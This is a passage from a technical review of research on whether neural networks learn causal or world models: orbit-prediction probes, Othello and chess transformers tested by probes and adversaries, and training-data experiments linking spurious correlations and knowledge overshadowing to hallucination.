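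Another control used real records of the Pacific climate, and its answer key was a source of error. The records include two indices that measure the same physical signal with opposite signs. If the key counts arrows between them as correct, a classical method called Granger causality ranks first of six, with a score of 0.82. Without those arrows it ranks last, with 0.61, and the network moves from fourth to first. The corrected key has only three true arrows, so even the corrected ranking means little.

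The control for sample size matters most for the learning link because it concerns what interventions add. In the original comparison, interventional data seemed to help the network much more than Lasso, and the difference was significant in all 12 settings (p < 0.00001). But adding interventional data also made the log longer. For example, adding 30 moments of intervention on each of ten variables to a 300-moment log would double its length to 600. Lade and colleagues therefore added a third log that was as long as the combined one but purely observational.

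Compared with this log, interventions raised the network's own score by only 0.03 to 0.05. The paper's abstract attributes roughly 60% of the original advantage to the extra data, but the body implies a larger share, so the exact figure is uncertain. The researchers had earlier repeated the experiment with 20 random starts instead of five and found the same effect. These repeats could not have exposed the mistake because each one gave the interventional side the same extra data.

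The network's remaining advantage over Lasso depended on the type of intervention. The original experiment had replaced a variable's value with a fresh random number at every step. When the researchers instead held the variable constant, which is the standard do(X = c), the advantage averaged 0.002 and was significant in only three of 12 settings. They object that setting the variable to random values is non-standard, but clinical trials also assign treatments at random, and random values can reveal more about a variable's effects than a constant does.

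The last control is more convincing. When Lade and colleagues gave Granger causality the same random-forcing data, its score rose by up to 0.095, compared with at most 0.054 for the network. The benefit therefore did not come from the network learning a mechanism. They argue that random forcing makes the forced variable itself unpredictable. This severely harms Lasso, which fits a separate equation to each variable, but does less harm to methods that pool information across variables.

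### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of planets from the shapes of their orbits. Isaac Newton later explained those orbits with a law of gravity, which also applied to problems that Kepler's ellipses could not solve. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network trained to predict orbits makes the same advance.

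Their method is the inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to extrapolate from limited data in one way rather than another. Unlike the probes described so far, this one does not read activations. It works in four steps:

1. Define the state, meaning the facts about a situation that fix everything relevant to what follows. For planets these are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
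2. Create a small data set in which the output depends only on the state, and train a copy of the network on it.
3. Record what the copy outputs for new inputs.
4. Repeat with many such data sets, and compare the outputs for pairs of inputs. A network that extrapolates from the state should give similar outputs for similar states and different outputs for different ones.

The researchers also used a simple world in which a walker moves along a line of five squares. The walker can step left, step right or pause, but cannot step off either end, and the training text lists these moves. After training, the transformer's top prediction was a legal move every time. The researchers then assigned each square a random label, 0 or 1, showed a copy of the network 100 labelled sequences, and tested it on others. Over many such trials, the transformer scored 0.48 for giving the same label to sequences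 that end on the same square, and 0.68 for distinguishing sequences that end on different squares. A perfect model would score 1 on both measures, and an uninformative model would score 0.

The transformer was more likely to confuse squares that allow the same moves, such as the three in the middle. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in four other types of network, but most scored higher. An LSTM, an older design that reads one token at a time and updates a running memory, scored 0.78 and 0.92. One possible reason is that an LSTM has to keep the exact square in its running memory to track later positions correctly, while a transformer can use the whole sequence at every step and so only needs to work out whether the walker is currently at an end.

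For the orbits, the researchers simulated ten million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and turned them into 20 billion tokens. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. Its forecasts for new solar systems explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position. Even a hundred steps ahead, its squared error was roughly a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet had not moved.

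The inductive bias probe gave a very different result. When the researchers trained copies of the network on simple functions of the Newtonian state, the copies often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for similar ones. In another test, they trained the network to predict the gravitational force on each planet in our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions at the other points were poor.

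They then trained it to predict the size of the force in thousands of systems. They analyzed its predictions with symbolic regression, software that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The software returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)). As a control, the researchers gave the true state to a very simple method that copies from the two most similar known cases. The software recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions in all five samples.

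The strange formulas show that the network's predictions do not follow Newton's law, but they don't show that the network contains a law made of nested cosines. If the predictions are inaccurate, symbolic regression may fit the errors, which differ from sample to sample.

A more serious objection is that the force depends on a planet's mass, which no network could learn from a record of positions because a light planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem in several ways. In the test on our solar system, they rescaled the forces so that each planet's largest force was 1, which removes the mass. In the larger test, they supplied two true forces for every new system. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses. The recovered formula, in which the force was proportional to m₁/eʳ, was still wrong, so the missing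 mass cannot explain the whole failure.

In a small additional test, three commercial language models from mid-2025 were given 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, with no indication that these ten values were forces. Most of their estimates of the force at the other positions were poor too. Newton's law was certainly in their training text, so the difficulty was recognising that it applied.

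### Kepler's ellipse or Newton's force

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attributed this failure to design choices that had made the force hard to learn, and they changed three of those choices.

The first concerns how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a token. Every token begins training with a random internal code, so the codes for neighbouring intervals are initially no more related than those for distant ones. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues found that the trained network's codes still formed a rough map. A linear probe explained 86% of the variation in the true coordinates, but a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. Without an accurate representation of distance, a network is unlikely to find a law that depends on it.

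More intervals make the map less accurate, but more data can offset this. In experiments with simple waves, doubling the number of intervals required about 2.2 times as much data to keep the same accuracy. The researchers avoided the problem by feeding in the coordinates as plain numbers.

With plain numbers, small errors build up when the network continues an orbit from its own predictions, and the simulated planet may fall into the sun or fly away. The second change therefore added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to handle slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, plain numbers gave better predictions than tokens at every training set size. Without noise, they could do worse than tokens when data were plentiful, which may explain why Vafa and colleagues had preferred tokens.

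Even with both changes, the network did not learn forces precisely. That required a third change, to the context length, meaning the number of past positions that the network can see. Physics suggests a context of two, because for a short time step Δt the next position is roughly

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)·Δt²

The terms 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) continue the motion in a straight line at constant speed. The acceleration a(t) comes from gravity. A network given only two positions can't extrapolate a curve from them, so it has to compute the effect of gravity from the planet's present distance and direction.

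The researchers then used linear probes to look for the force and for the shape of the orbit. The table gives the approximate share of the variation that the best probe explained, where 1 is perfect:

| Quantity | Network that sees 2 positions | Network that sees 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational force | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| Size and shape of the ellipse | 0.9 | 0.998 |

With a short context, the network resembles a Newtonian model, while with a long one it resembles a Keplerian model, fitting an ellipse to all the points in its context and continuing along the curve. The long-context network predicted better because using many points averages out noise. In this experiment, choosing the network with the lower prediction error would therefore have meant choosing the less causal model.

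On undisturbed orbits the two approaches make the same predictions, so ordinary orbital data cannot show which one a network uses, just as the engineer's log could not show which of the three wirings the lights had. An intervention could. If a push raised the speed of a planet on a circular orbit by 20%, Newton's law implies that the planet would move onto an ellipse reaching about 2.6 times its original distance from the sun. A network that computes the force from the last two positions could follow the planet outwards, while one that fits a single ellipse to the whole record would at first make errors because the record would still include the old orbit. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would cope better with unfamiliar situations.

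Their success also depends on simplifications. Every orbit in their data has the same sun, whereas the suns that Vafa and colleagues simulated differed up to tenfold in mass. If the sun's mass is unknown, two positions do not determine the acceleration, so no network with a context of two positions could predict the third. It would need at least one more position to estimate the strength of the sun's pull.

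The probe's score for force is weaker evidence than it seems that the network calculates force. Rearranging the equation shows that acceleration is proportional to r(t + Δt) − 2r(t) + r(t − Δt). A network that receives two positions and correctly predicts the next one therefore already has almost everything a linear probe needs to decode the force, whether or not it calculates the force to make its prediction. Overwriting the decoded force and checking whether the predictions change to match, as Butkus and Kriegeskorte did with their weights, would be a stronger test.

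### Why the results differ

The studies trained networks on different kinds of data and set different standards for success:

| Study | Interventions in the training data? | What counted as structure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butkus and Kriegeskorte | Yes | Correct counterfactuals without examples, and weights that can be overwritten | Found |
| Mohammadpour and Franke | No | Correct inference about the parent in an untaught case | Found, approximately |
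| Lade and colleagues | In some tests | Arrows read directly from the weights | No better than simple methods |
| Vafa and colleagues | No | Extrapolation that follows the Newtonian state | Not found |
| Liu, Sanborn and colleagues | No | Force that a linear probe can read | Found precisely only with a short context |

Interventions explain much of the difference between the SCM and orbit results. In the artificial language, a network that did not distinguish setting a variable from observing it would have mispredicted a large share of the strings. The orbital data contained no interventions, so a network could reach a very low loss without representing force. But interventions are not enough by themselves, since interventional data did little for Lade and colleagues' network.

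The variety of tasks also matters. The strings about one SCM included many questions whose answers all depended on the same ten weights, so a network that stored the weights once could answer them all. The orbital network was trained on millions of solar systems, but only to predict the next position. For language models, the variety differs by subject. Text about a common medicine describes its effects in trials, case reports, warnings and advice, and a single representation of what the medicine does would help to predict all of them. For an obscure subject that appears in a few similar sentences, training does no more to favor learning the mechanism than it did for the orbital network.

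Designers can make up for what the data lack by building in a bias, but they have to know which one. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues chose a context of two because they knew that Newton's law needs only the present position and velocity. Nobody knows a comparable restriction for text, where the clue that identifies a murderer may appear 300 pages before the name. Language models also read tokens and have very long contexts, both of which favoured curve-fitting in the orbital experiments. The comparison is loose, because words, unlike coordinates, have no simple map that turning them into tokens could spoil.

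Finally, the standards differ in strength. A probe may find information in a network that the network doesn't use to produce its output. A network may also use the information for the task it was trained on, as the overwriting experiment shows for the SCMs, but not rely on it when it learns a new task. Vafa and colleagues require that it rely on the information for new tasks too. This standard is the strictest and the closest to the error link, because people constantly ask language models questions in forms that the training text did not contain. A mechanism that the model uses only for familiar questions will not prevent false answers to unfamiliar ones.

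## Board games: do errors occur where structure is missing?

Researchers can measure how well a network has learned a board game's structure separately from the errors it makes, because they know the exact position after every move and which moves the rules allow.

An illegal move is a good stand-in for a hallucination about a fact determined by structure. If a network trained on records of chess games continues with "bishop from f1 to b5", the move implies that a bishop stands on f1 and that nothing blocks its path. If a pawn is in the way, the implied claim is false, much like the statement by Liu and colleagues' agent that it would click a "Submit" button that did not exist. A short program can check every move, so nobody has to interpret the output. The earlier moves completely determine the position, so the network never has to look up a missing fact. Because the training records contain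 only legal moves, a perfect predictor would never make an illegal one.

Board games leave out much of what makes hallucination hard to cure. They involve no arbitrary facts, and the networks trained on them cannot abstain, so they must continue the game even from a position they have tracked badly. These networks are also trained only on their game, whereas people can ask general language models about chess in words. Board games therefore test the link between missing structure and errors where it is most likely to hold. A failure here would be strong evidence against the link, but a success would not show that it extends to arbitrary facts such as birthdays.

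### Boards inside networks

*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2021) trained a transformer on 200,000 chess games, with each move written as a pair of squares. For example, "f1b5" means that the piece on f1 moves to b5. The paper tested the transformer by giving it the moves of a game followed by a starting square, such as "f1". The transformer then had to predict a square that the piece there could legally reach, without being told which piece it was. When the starting square held the piece that the player actually moved next, the transformer predicted a legal square 97.7% of the time.

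Most later work used Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022) trained a transformer on 20 million random legal games. In new games, the move it ranked highest was illegal 0.01% of the time. Memorising games cannot explain this, because a version trained without games that began with one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of 0.02%.

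Li and colleagues then tested whether probes could read the board from the network's activations. A small two-layer network used as a probe misread as few as 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% when applied to an untrained transformer. Linear probes misread at least 20%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that the more powerful probe might have worked out the board by itself. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed that doubt. They found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, not whether it is black or white. A linear probe that classified squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" was correct for up to 99.6% of them.

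The network also uses this board. Li and colleagues edited the activations until the probe classified one disc as the other colour, the same kind of test that Butkus and Kriegeskorte later applied to an SCM. The network's predictions then differed from the legal moves on the edited board by 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 without the edit. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, ran a similar test on a network trained on 16 million human chess games. He picked a piece the network was about to move and deleted it from the internal board, leaving the written record unchanged. After the deletion, 92% of the network's moves were legal on the board without that piece, compared with about 41% before.

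Later studies support these findings. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports similar board features in seven language models retrained on Othello. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained each network on two Othello variants with different rules and could still steer its moves by editing its internal representation of the board.

This is good evidence for the learning link. The records consist entirely of actions, so a network that tracks the board has learned what each action changes. It is weak evidence for the error link, because the networks made too few errors to show where errors come from. Li and colleagues also trained a second network on a much smaller set of championship games. It chose illegal moves 5.17% of the time, and their best probe misclassified 9.4% of board squares. So the network with the less accurate representation of the board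 also made more errors, but both problems could have been caused by the smaller training set or by training only on games played to win.

### Attention as a causal model

Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, asked directly whether a network errs where its causal structure is weak. They looked for that structure in attention, the part of a transformer that carries information from one position in a sequence to another. For each move, an attention head assigns weights to that move and all earlier ones. The weights add up to 1, and the head mixes information from the moves in those proportions. If A is the table of weights, with one row per move, and V holds the information from each move, the head's output is

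Z = AV

Rohekar and colleagues compare this with a linear SCM, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus noise. If G is the table of direct effects and U the noise, then X = GX + U, and solving for X gives

X = (I − G)⁻¹U

Here I is the identity matrix, and each entry of (I − G)⁻¹ is the total effect of one variable on another, summed over every path. Since the two equations have the same form, the researchers match the outputs Z with the variables X and the values V with the noise U. They divide each row of the last layer's attention matrix by that move's attention weight on itself, and equate the result with (I − G)⁻¹.

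Suppose the attention rows for three moves are (1), (1/3, 2/3) and (1/7, 2/7, 4/7). Dividing each row by its last entry gives (1), (0.5, 1) and (0.25, 0.5, 1). The opening move has a total effect of 0.25 on the third move. This equals 0.5 × 0.5, the effect that passes through the second move, so the opening move has no direct effect on the third.

Real matrices are less tidy, so the researchers use statistical tests. They assume the noise terms are independent with variance 1, which lets them calculate how strongly any two moves should correlate. An algorithm then tests pairs of moves for conditional independence. In the example, the opening and third moves correlate, but the correlation disappears once we hold the second move fixed, so the algorithm removes their link. The algorithm produces a separate graph for every head in every game.

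In one of their Othello examples, Black's opening move flips a disc, and White's reply flips a different one. Black's next move is possible only because of the disc that the opening move flipped. White's next move requires both the opening move and White's reply. The recovered graph has exactly three arrows, one for each of these dependencies, and none between the opening move and White's reply.

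To score how distinct a graph is, Rohekar and colleagues use the p-values from the tests. A p-value is the probability that two independent moves would show a correlation at least as strong as the one found. Independent pairs should give p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, while dependent pairs should give values bunched near 0. The researchers split the values at 0.01 and measure the entropy, or spread, of each group:

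R = H_ind − H_dep

H_ind is the entropy of the values above the threshold, and H_dep is the entropy of the values below it. R is high when the tests clearly separate related moves from unrelated ones.

### Confidence before legal and illegal moves

Rohekar and colleagues applied the score to the championship-trained Othello network and to a chess network from Toshniwal and colleagues. They tested both on games of random legal moves, which are quite unlike games people play to win. The Othello network's next move was legal 95% of the time on average across game lengths, but only 88% of the time after 15 moves. The researchers focused on games of 10 to 30 moves because the network might play the first few moves from memory.

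In Othello, average confidence was higher before legal moves than before illegal ones at every game length tested. The difference was statistically significant at the four lengths from 15 to 22 moves, but only when the score used all the independence tests needed to build the graph. With raw correlations alone, it was significant only at 20 moves. This favours the researchers' interpretation, since the graph seems to contain information that the raw attention weights do not. However, the four significant results are weaker evidence than four independent ones would be, because each length uses the same 1,000 games, cut off at a different point. In both Othello and chess, the share of legal moves also rose with the confidence score.

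The researchers also scored the confidence of all eight attention heads in the last layer in each of the 1,000 games, switched off a growing share of them, and let the network choose its next move. Switching off the heads with the lowest confidence led to fewer illegal moves than switching off those with the highest.

These results do not establish the abstract's claim that when the network generates illegal moves, "it also fails to capture a causal structure". Although the average scores differ, many illegal moves may follow high scores and many legal moves may follow low ones.

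The step from attention to causes also has problems. The same algebra turns any attention matrix into a table G, even an untrained network's, so the equation alone is no evidence that attention is causal. The assumption of linear effects fits Othello badly, because White's second move in the example needs both earlier moves, whereas in a weighted sum a large contribution from one cause can make up for the absence of another. The assumption of independent noise is doubtful too. By the last layer, the values in V have already passed through seven layers of attention, so each one contains information about earlier moves. Rohekar and colleagues acknowledge that attention captures only associations, Pearl's first level. Their arrows come from the order of the moves and from standard causal assumptions such as faithfulness.

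The score could still be a useful warning sign even if the derivation is wrong. But to support the error link, weak structure has to cause the illegal moves, and a hard or unfamiliar position might both blur the attention pattern and lead to an illegal move. Toshniwal and colleagues found that error rates in chess differed greatly between positions. When the king was in check and their test asked the network to move some other piece, 7 of 26 answers left the king under attack. When the king was not in check and another piece moved, none of 835 did. Comparing games of equal length controls for only part of the variation in difficulty.

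The head-removal experiment partly answers the objection, because it changes the network and not the position. But it removes everything a head does. Heads with high scores may contribute more to the network's output, in which case removing them would hurt performance whatever the score measured. It would help to know whether R predicts illegal moves better than a simpler signal, such as the probability the network gives its chosen move, but Rohekar and colleagues compare R only with versions of itself that use fewer tests.

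### Illegal moves from a correct board

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, examined whether a network makes illegal moves even when its activations contain the correct board. If illegal moves come from missing structure, such a network should rarely make them.

They trained 24 chess networks of 86 million parameters each, using four training methods on six collections of games. Three collections held 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random legal games. The other three held purposeful play: 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games by the chess program Stockfish against other programs, and 16 million games by people on the website Lichess. One method was ordinary next-token prediction. Another trained the network to spread its probability equally over all legal continuations, which shows it what the rules allow in every position.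 The other two methods each added a linear board probe to one of these and trained it alongside the network. Each square the probe misread raised the loss, so training pushed the network to make the board readable.

On new games, the networks trained on the three largest collections made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time. Balogh and Jelasity then tested whether these networks were sound, meaning that they never continue a legal game with an illegal move. An adversary played White, making only legal moves, and tried to make the network play an illegal one. The strongest adversary chose the legal move after which the network gave the highest probability to any single illegal reply. Its games started from 1,000 ten-move openings taken from the network's training games.

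No network was sound. The adversary succeeded in 97.2% of games against the network trained on 10 million random games by next-token prediction. These games lasted about 50 more moves on average, and the network made about half of those moves. At its usual error rate of 0.14% per move, it would have made an error in only about 4% of such games, so its errors must cluster in positions that the adversary can find.

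The network trained on Lichess games looked much sounder, since the adversary beat it in just under 40% of games. But the adversary won 86% of games when play began with 60 random moves instead of a familiar opening. Part of the network's apparent soundness came from staying in positions that people often reach.

These successes include both illegal moves and false endings, in which the network wrongly predicted that play was over. Against the network trained on 10 million random games, 44.5% of all games ended in an illegal move and 50.2% in a false ending. Random games end only when the rules require it, so a false ending is also an error about something the rules determine. But human players often resign, so a network trained on their games may predict an ending without getting any rule wrong. When the adversary played the Lichess network's own top-ranked moves for White, it succeeded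 in 28.7% of games, but only 3% of all games ended in an illegal move.

The networks trained with a probe give the clearest evidence about the error link, because they differ from the ordinary ones mainly in how well we can read their boards:

| | 10 million random games | The same, with probe | 16 million Lichess games | The same, with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal moves in new games | 99.86% | 99.85% | 99.85% | 99.83% |
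| Squares read correctly in new games | 95.5% | 100% | 97.0% | 100% |
| Success of the strongest adversary | 97.2% | 97.6% | about 39% | about 35% |
| Forced illegal moves that would be legal on the probe's board | 14.4% | 5.1% | 19.3% | 2.3% |

Making the board almost perfectly readable left legality unchanged in ordinary games and made little difference against the adversary.

The last row comes from a different adversary, which chose its moves to make the probe misread the board as badly as possible. This attack should have worked well if the network took its moves from the board that the probe reads. The adversary did confuse the probe, but it beat the ordinary network trained on 10 million random games in only 54.1% of games, compared with 67.3% for an adversary that moved at random. When the network did make an illegal move, it was usually illegal on the probe's board as well. The paper's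 main text describes these percentages the other way round, but only the version in the table's caption, used here, fits the paper's argument and its near-perfect probes.

This last result is weaker than it looks for the ordinary networks. A probe that reads 97% of squares correctly still gets about two squares wrong on a typical board, and an illegal move can also be illegal on a slightly wrong board. The result is much more convincing for the networks trained with a probe, whose boards were almost always right in normal play.

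### Holding structure and using it

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their models the extracted boards play no causal role in predicting the next token, but their evidence doesn't establish this. Their probes read only the last layer, after which the network converts its activations into probabilities for the next token. A network could use the board in its middle layers to work out the legal moves and still carry a copy to the last layer, where changing it would have little effect. Balogh and Jelasity also found that the direction in the activations that would most improve the probe's output is almost perpendicular to the one that would most improve the next-token prediction. But two random directions in a space of 768 dimensions are usually nearly perpendicular anyway. When Karvonen changed the board representation in the layers that compute the move, the model's moves changed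 with it.

The two sets of results fit together if networks use the board often but not always. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the usual account, in which the network updates its board and then reads off the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of an Othello game, the network often has the correct list of legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, so this account is incomplete. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough late in the game, when almost any empty square is a legal move. Editing the network's internal board still changed its moves at that stage, so it seems to combine several methods. A shortcut that works in nearly every familiar game could then produce an illegal move in a position chosen to make it fail, even though the same activations contain the correct board.

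Even a network that uses its internal board has to apply the rules correctly. Among the errors that Balogh and Jelasity provoked, the most common included moving a piece that was blocked or unable to answer a check, jumping over other pieces, and castling illegally. They put errors that clearly reveal a wrong board, such as moving a piece from an empty square, in a separate category. Toshniwal and colleagues saw the same pattern as training data grew. Mistakes about which piece stood on a square fell quickly, while mistakes that could be avoided only by considering several pieces together, such as overlooking a blocked path or an exposed king, fell more slowly.

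Training may also make a network represent some squares less reliably than others. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) separated the sources of the training signal for each square in Othello. Squares that affect the next legal move receive a direct signal from the loss on that move. Other squares receive only indirect signals, from later moves and from computations that the network shares across positions, and linear probes read them less accurately. Those squares may still determine whether a move is legal a few turns later.

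Game length is another problem. Many of Balogh and Jelasity's networks, especially those trained on a large collection of games to predict all legal moves, broke down abruptly after move 150, the length of the longest training games, even though the rules of chess don't change there. These failures inflate the adversaries' success rates against such networks, but they show that correct play within the training range can depend on something other than the position.

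Extra information about the board can reduce errors when the network has to use it in its predictions. Toshniwal and colleagues inserted the name of the moving piece before some of the moves in their training games, so the network had to predict piece names and could use them to predict moves. They left the names out of the test games. With 15,000 training games, this raised the share of legal answers from 74.0% to 88.4%. Answers that moved a piece in a way its type never moves fell from 168 per 1,000 to 20, while answers that were blocked by another piece rose from 48 to 58. Errors therefore fell mainly where the added information applied. With 200,000 games the benefit vanished, presumably because the network had learned to track the pieces without the names.

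This small experiment supports the link between missing structure and errors better than Rohekar and colleagues' correlation does, because the researchers changed the information and a particular kind of error became less frequent. However, Balogh and Jelasity's training made the board readable by probes but did nothing more to make the network use it, and the errors stayed. In board games, then, structure prevents false moves only when the network relies on it to choose the move.

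The confidence score might measure that reliance, because attention carries information the network is using at the time. Rohekar and colleagues did not compare the score with a board probe, and Balogh and Jelasity did not examine attention, so it is unknown whether confidence drops in positions where the network represents the board correctly but makes an illegal move. If it does, researchers could correct the attention pattern in those positions and check whether the move becomes legal.

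## Experiments that change the training data

Board games contain no arbitrary facts, so studies of them cannot show whether missing causal knowledge contributes to false answers about birthplaces or employers. Other researchers write or modify the training data to vary one feature, such as how often two things occur together, and measure how the model's answers change.

### Surnames that predict birthplaces

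In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) attribute an important class of hallucinations to spurious correlations. They invented 20,000 people, each with a first name, middle name, surname and six attributes: date of birth, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and employer's city. To correlate surnames with attributes, they gave each person the value assigned to their surname with probability ρ, and otherwise a value picked at random from all the possible ones. Surnames are unrelated to the attributes at ρ = 0, and at ρ = 0.9 about nine in ten people with the same surname share a birth city.

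The researchers trained small transformers from scratch on 50 short descriptions of each of 10,000 people, then on questions and answers covering half of those people. They added questions about people who appeared in no description, with "I don't know" as the correct answer. The final test covered 5,000 known people and 5,000 unknown ones. The unknown people's names came from the same distribution as the known people's, so an unusual name could not reveal that a person was unknown.

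As ρ rose, the models recalled fewer facts about known people and declined fewer questions about unknown ones. Models with a billion parameters did no better in this respect than models with 100 million.

Reliance on surnames should not by itself explain the fall in recall, because at ρ = 0.9 a model that ignored the descriptions and always gave the surname's attribute would still be right about 90% of the time. The refusal training may be partly responsible. A network that identifies people largely by surname has trouble distinguishing known people from unknown ones, so it may refuse some questions it could answer and answer some it should refuse.

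Wang, Dong and colleagues also tested five ways of detecting unfounded answers, including the model's uncertainty about its words and a linear probe on its activations. They created strangers by changing the middle names of 2,000 known people, then asked the model where each person was born. Each detector had to distinguish answers about known people from answers about strangers. Some did this well at ρ = 0, but most failed at ρ = 0.9. The result was similar when the researchers trained SmolLM2, an existing language model with 1.7 billion parameters, on the same kind of data.

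This test measures something slightly different from hallucination as this report defines it. A stranger invented by changing a middle name has no true birthplace, so a claim about that birthplace is "unknown", like a claim about the population of Freedonia. The detectors failed to separate remembered answers from inferred ones, which differs from failing to separate true answers from false ones.

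### The same pattern in large models

Nobody can set ρ for a commercial model, so Wang, Dong and colleagues used a stand-in. They asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller open models the questions in SimpleQA, ten times each, and took the most common answer. They then measured how often the things named in the question and in that answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles:

J = articles that mention both / articles that mention either

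The models' stated confidence rose with J, and so did the share of the ten attempts that produced the same answer. In the two smaller models, detectors of wrong answers got steadily worse as J rose, and most were barely better than chance on the group of questions with the highest J.

In one example, the model had to name the academic society that elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. It answered the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), but the correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. "Computer scientist" has a J of 0.0785 with the wrong answer and 0.0099 with the right one. Wang, Dong and colleagues conclude that the link between the profession and the ACM overrode the fact about Adve. But Adve's name also has a higher J with the wrong answer (0.0006 against 0.0002), so the evidence about her also favored the wrong answer.

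J is a weak proxy for spurious correlation because true facts raise it too. For example, Paris and France share many articles because Paris is in France. The confidence averages also appear to combine right and wrong answers, and a model might reasonably be more confident about things that people often write about together. The detector results are more informative because a detector succeeds only if it separates right answers from wrong ones.

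### The kernel-regression argument

Wang, Dong and colleagues analyse a simpler learner, kernel regression, to explain why detection fails. It predicts the label of a new point from the labels of its training points, giving nearby points more weight. Each label is +1 or −1. In some regions of the space, 99% of the labels agree, as when a surname strongly predicts a birthplace. In the other regions the labels are random, so the learner can only memorise them. The absolute value of the learner's output, from 0 to 1, serves as its confidence, and a detector flags every answer whose confidence is below some threshold.

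The result depends on how far the learner spreads what it has seen:

- A smoothing learner averages over neighbours. Its confidence is about 0.98 throughout the regular regions and about 0 elsewhere, so the detector flags even coin-toss labels that were in the training data.
- A learner with a very short reach memorises the training points and outputs 0 everywhere else. The detector then works perfectly, but the learner cannot generalise at all.
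- A learner that memorises its training points and follows the local average elsewhere is confident about everything in the training data and unsure about new points in the coin-toss regions. On new points in the regular regions, however, its confidence approaches 0.98, so no threshold below that figure catches them.

The researchers argue that large networks resemble the third learner. If so, any network that generalises well will give some confident answers that were not in its training data, and will give more of them as ρ rises.

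The proof's definition counts all such answers as hallucinations, although 99% of them are true in the regular regions. On new points, high-confidence answers are more likely to be true, because answers in the coin-toss regions are right only half the time. But the 1% of answers that are false in the regular regions look just like the true ones.

### Would a causal model guess differently?

A model that had learned exactly why surnames and birthplaces go together would also use the surname to predict a birthplace. A family's origin influences both, so it is a confounder, as rain is for umbrellas and wet streets. The surname is still good evidence of where someone was born, because that question is about association. The confounder changes the answer only when something other than the family's origin sets the surname. If a woman from Lyon takes the name Petrov when she marries, her new name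 is no evidence of where she was born, and only a model with the right causal structure would ignore it.

In the invented data, the program computed each attribute from the surname with probability ρ. The surname was therefore a direct cause of the attribute, so the correlation was not spurious by the definition used here.

With 100 possible birth cities and a ρ of 0.9, a guess based on the surname is right for 90.1% of unseen people generated by the same program, compared with 1% for a guess that ignores the surname. A stronger correlation therefore makes guesses more accurate. It raises the number of false statements only if it leads the model to answer questions it would otherwise have declined, or to override a fact it has learned.

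Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, draws the opposite conclusion from an experiment with family names. He argues that hallucination is "causal blindness", because next-token training teaches a model the probability of Y given X and not the probability of Y given do(X). As a remedy, he recommends changing the reward in later training so that it no longer depends on spurious features of the question:

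r_causal(y) = Σ r(y, z) P(z), summing over all z

Here r(y, z) is the rating of answer y when the spurious feature has the value z, and P(z) is how common that value is. If z is the surname, "born in Moscow" gets the same rating for a Petrov as for a Smith. This training doesn't reward the model for using the surname, and if the model had to name one of the 100 cities, it would be right 1% of the time. The method could reduce false statements only by making the model say "I don't know" more often, which developers can encourage directly.

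The fault in the surname experiment may therefore lie in how the model presents its answer. "Probably Moscow, judging by the name" fairly states what the evidence supports, while "She was born in Moscow" presents an inference as a recorded fact. To avoid presenting inferences this way, a model has to keep track of whether its answer came from a record or a pattern, which it cannot determine from knowing what causes people to be born where they are.

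Causal knowledge would still help when a proxy such as surname stops predicting the answer, as with married names, stage names and the grandchildren of emigrants. Fokoué argues more generally that a predictor must fail in some settings if it relies on a feature whose link to the answer changes between them. The surname experiment did not test the situation in which a causal model has an advantage, because the link between surname and answer stayed the same for everyone.

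### When a common pattern overrides a recorded fact

When a person doesn't appear in the training data, a model has only the pattern to go on. But a model can follow the pattern even when the training data contain the right answer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) call this knowledge overshadowing in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*. When they asked the open model OLMo for outstanding female AI scientists, its list included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men.

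They then produced the effect deliberately by fine-tuning models on statements about invented events and people. Each data set contained a popular type of statement and a rarer type that differed from it in one detail, in ratios from 10:1 to 100:1. The hallucination rate is the share of rare questions that get the popular answer, divided by the share of popular questions that the model answers correctly. For Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters, the rates were:

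| Type of question | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When an event happened | 45.7% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 70.5% |
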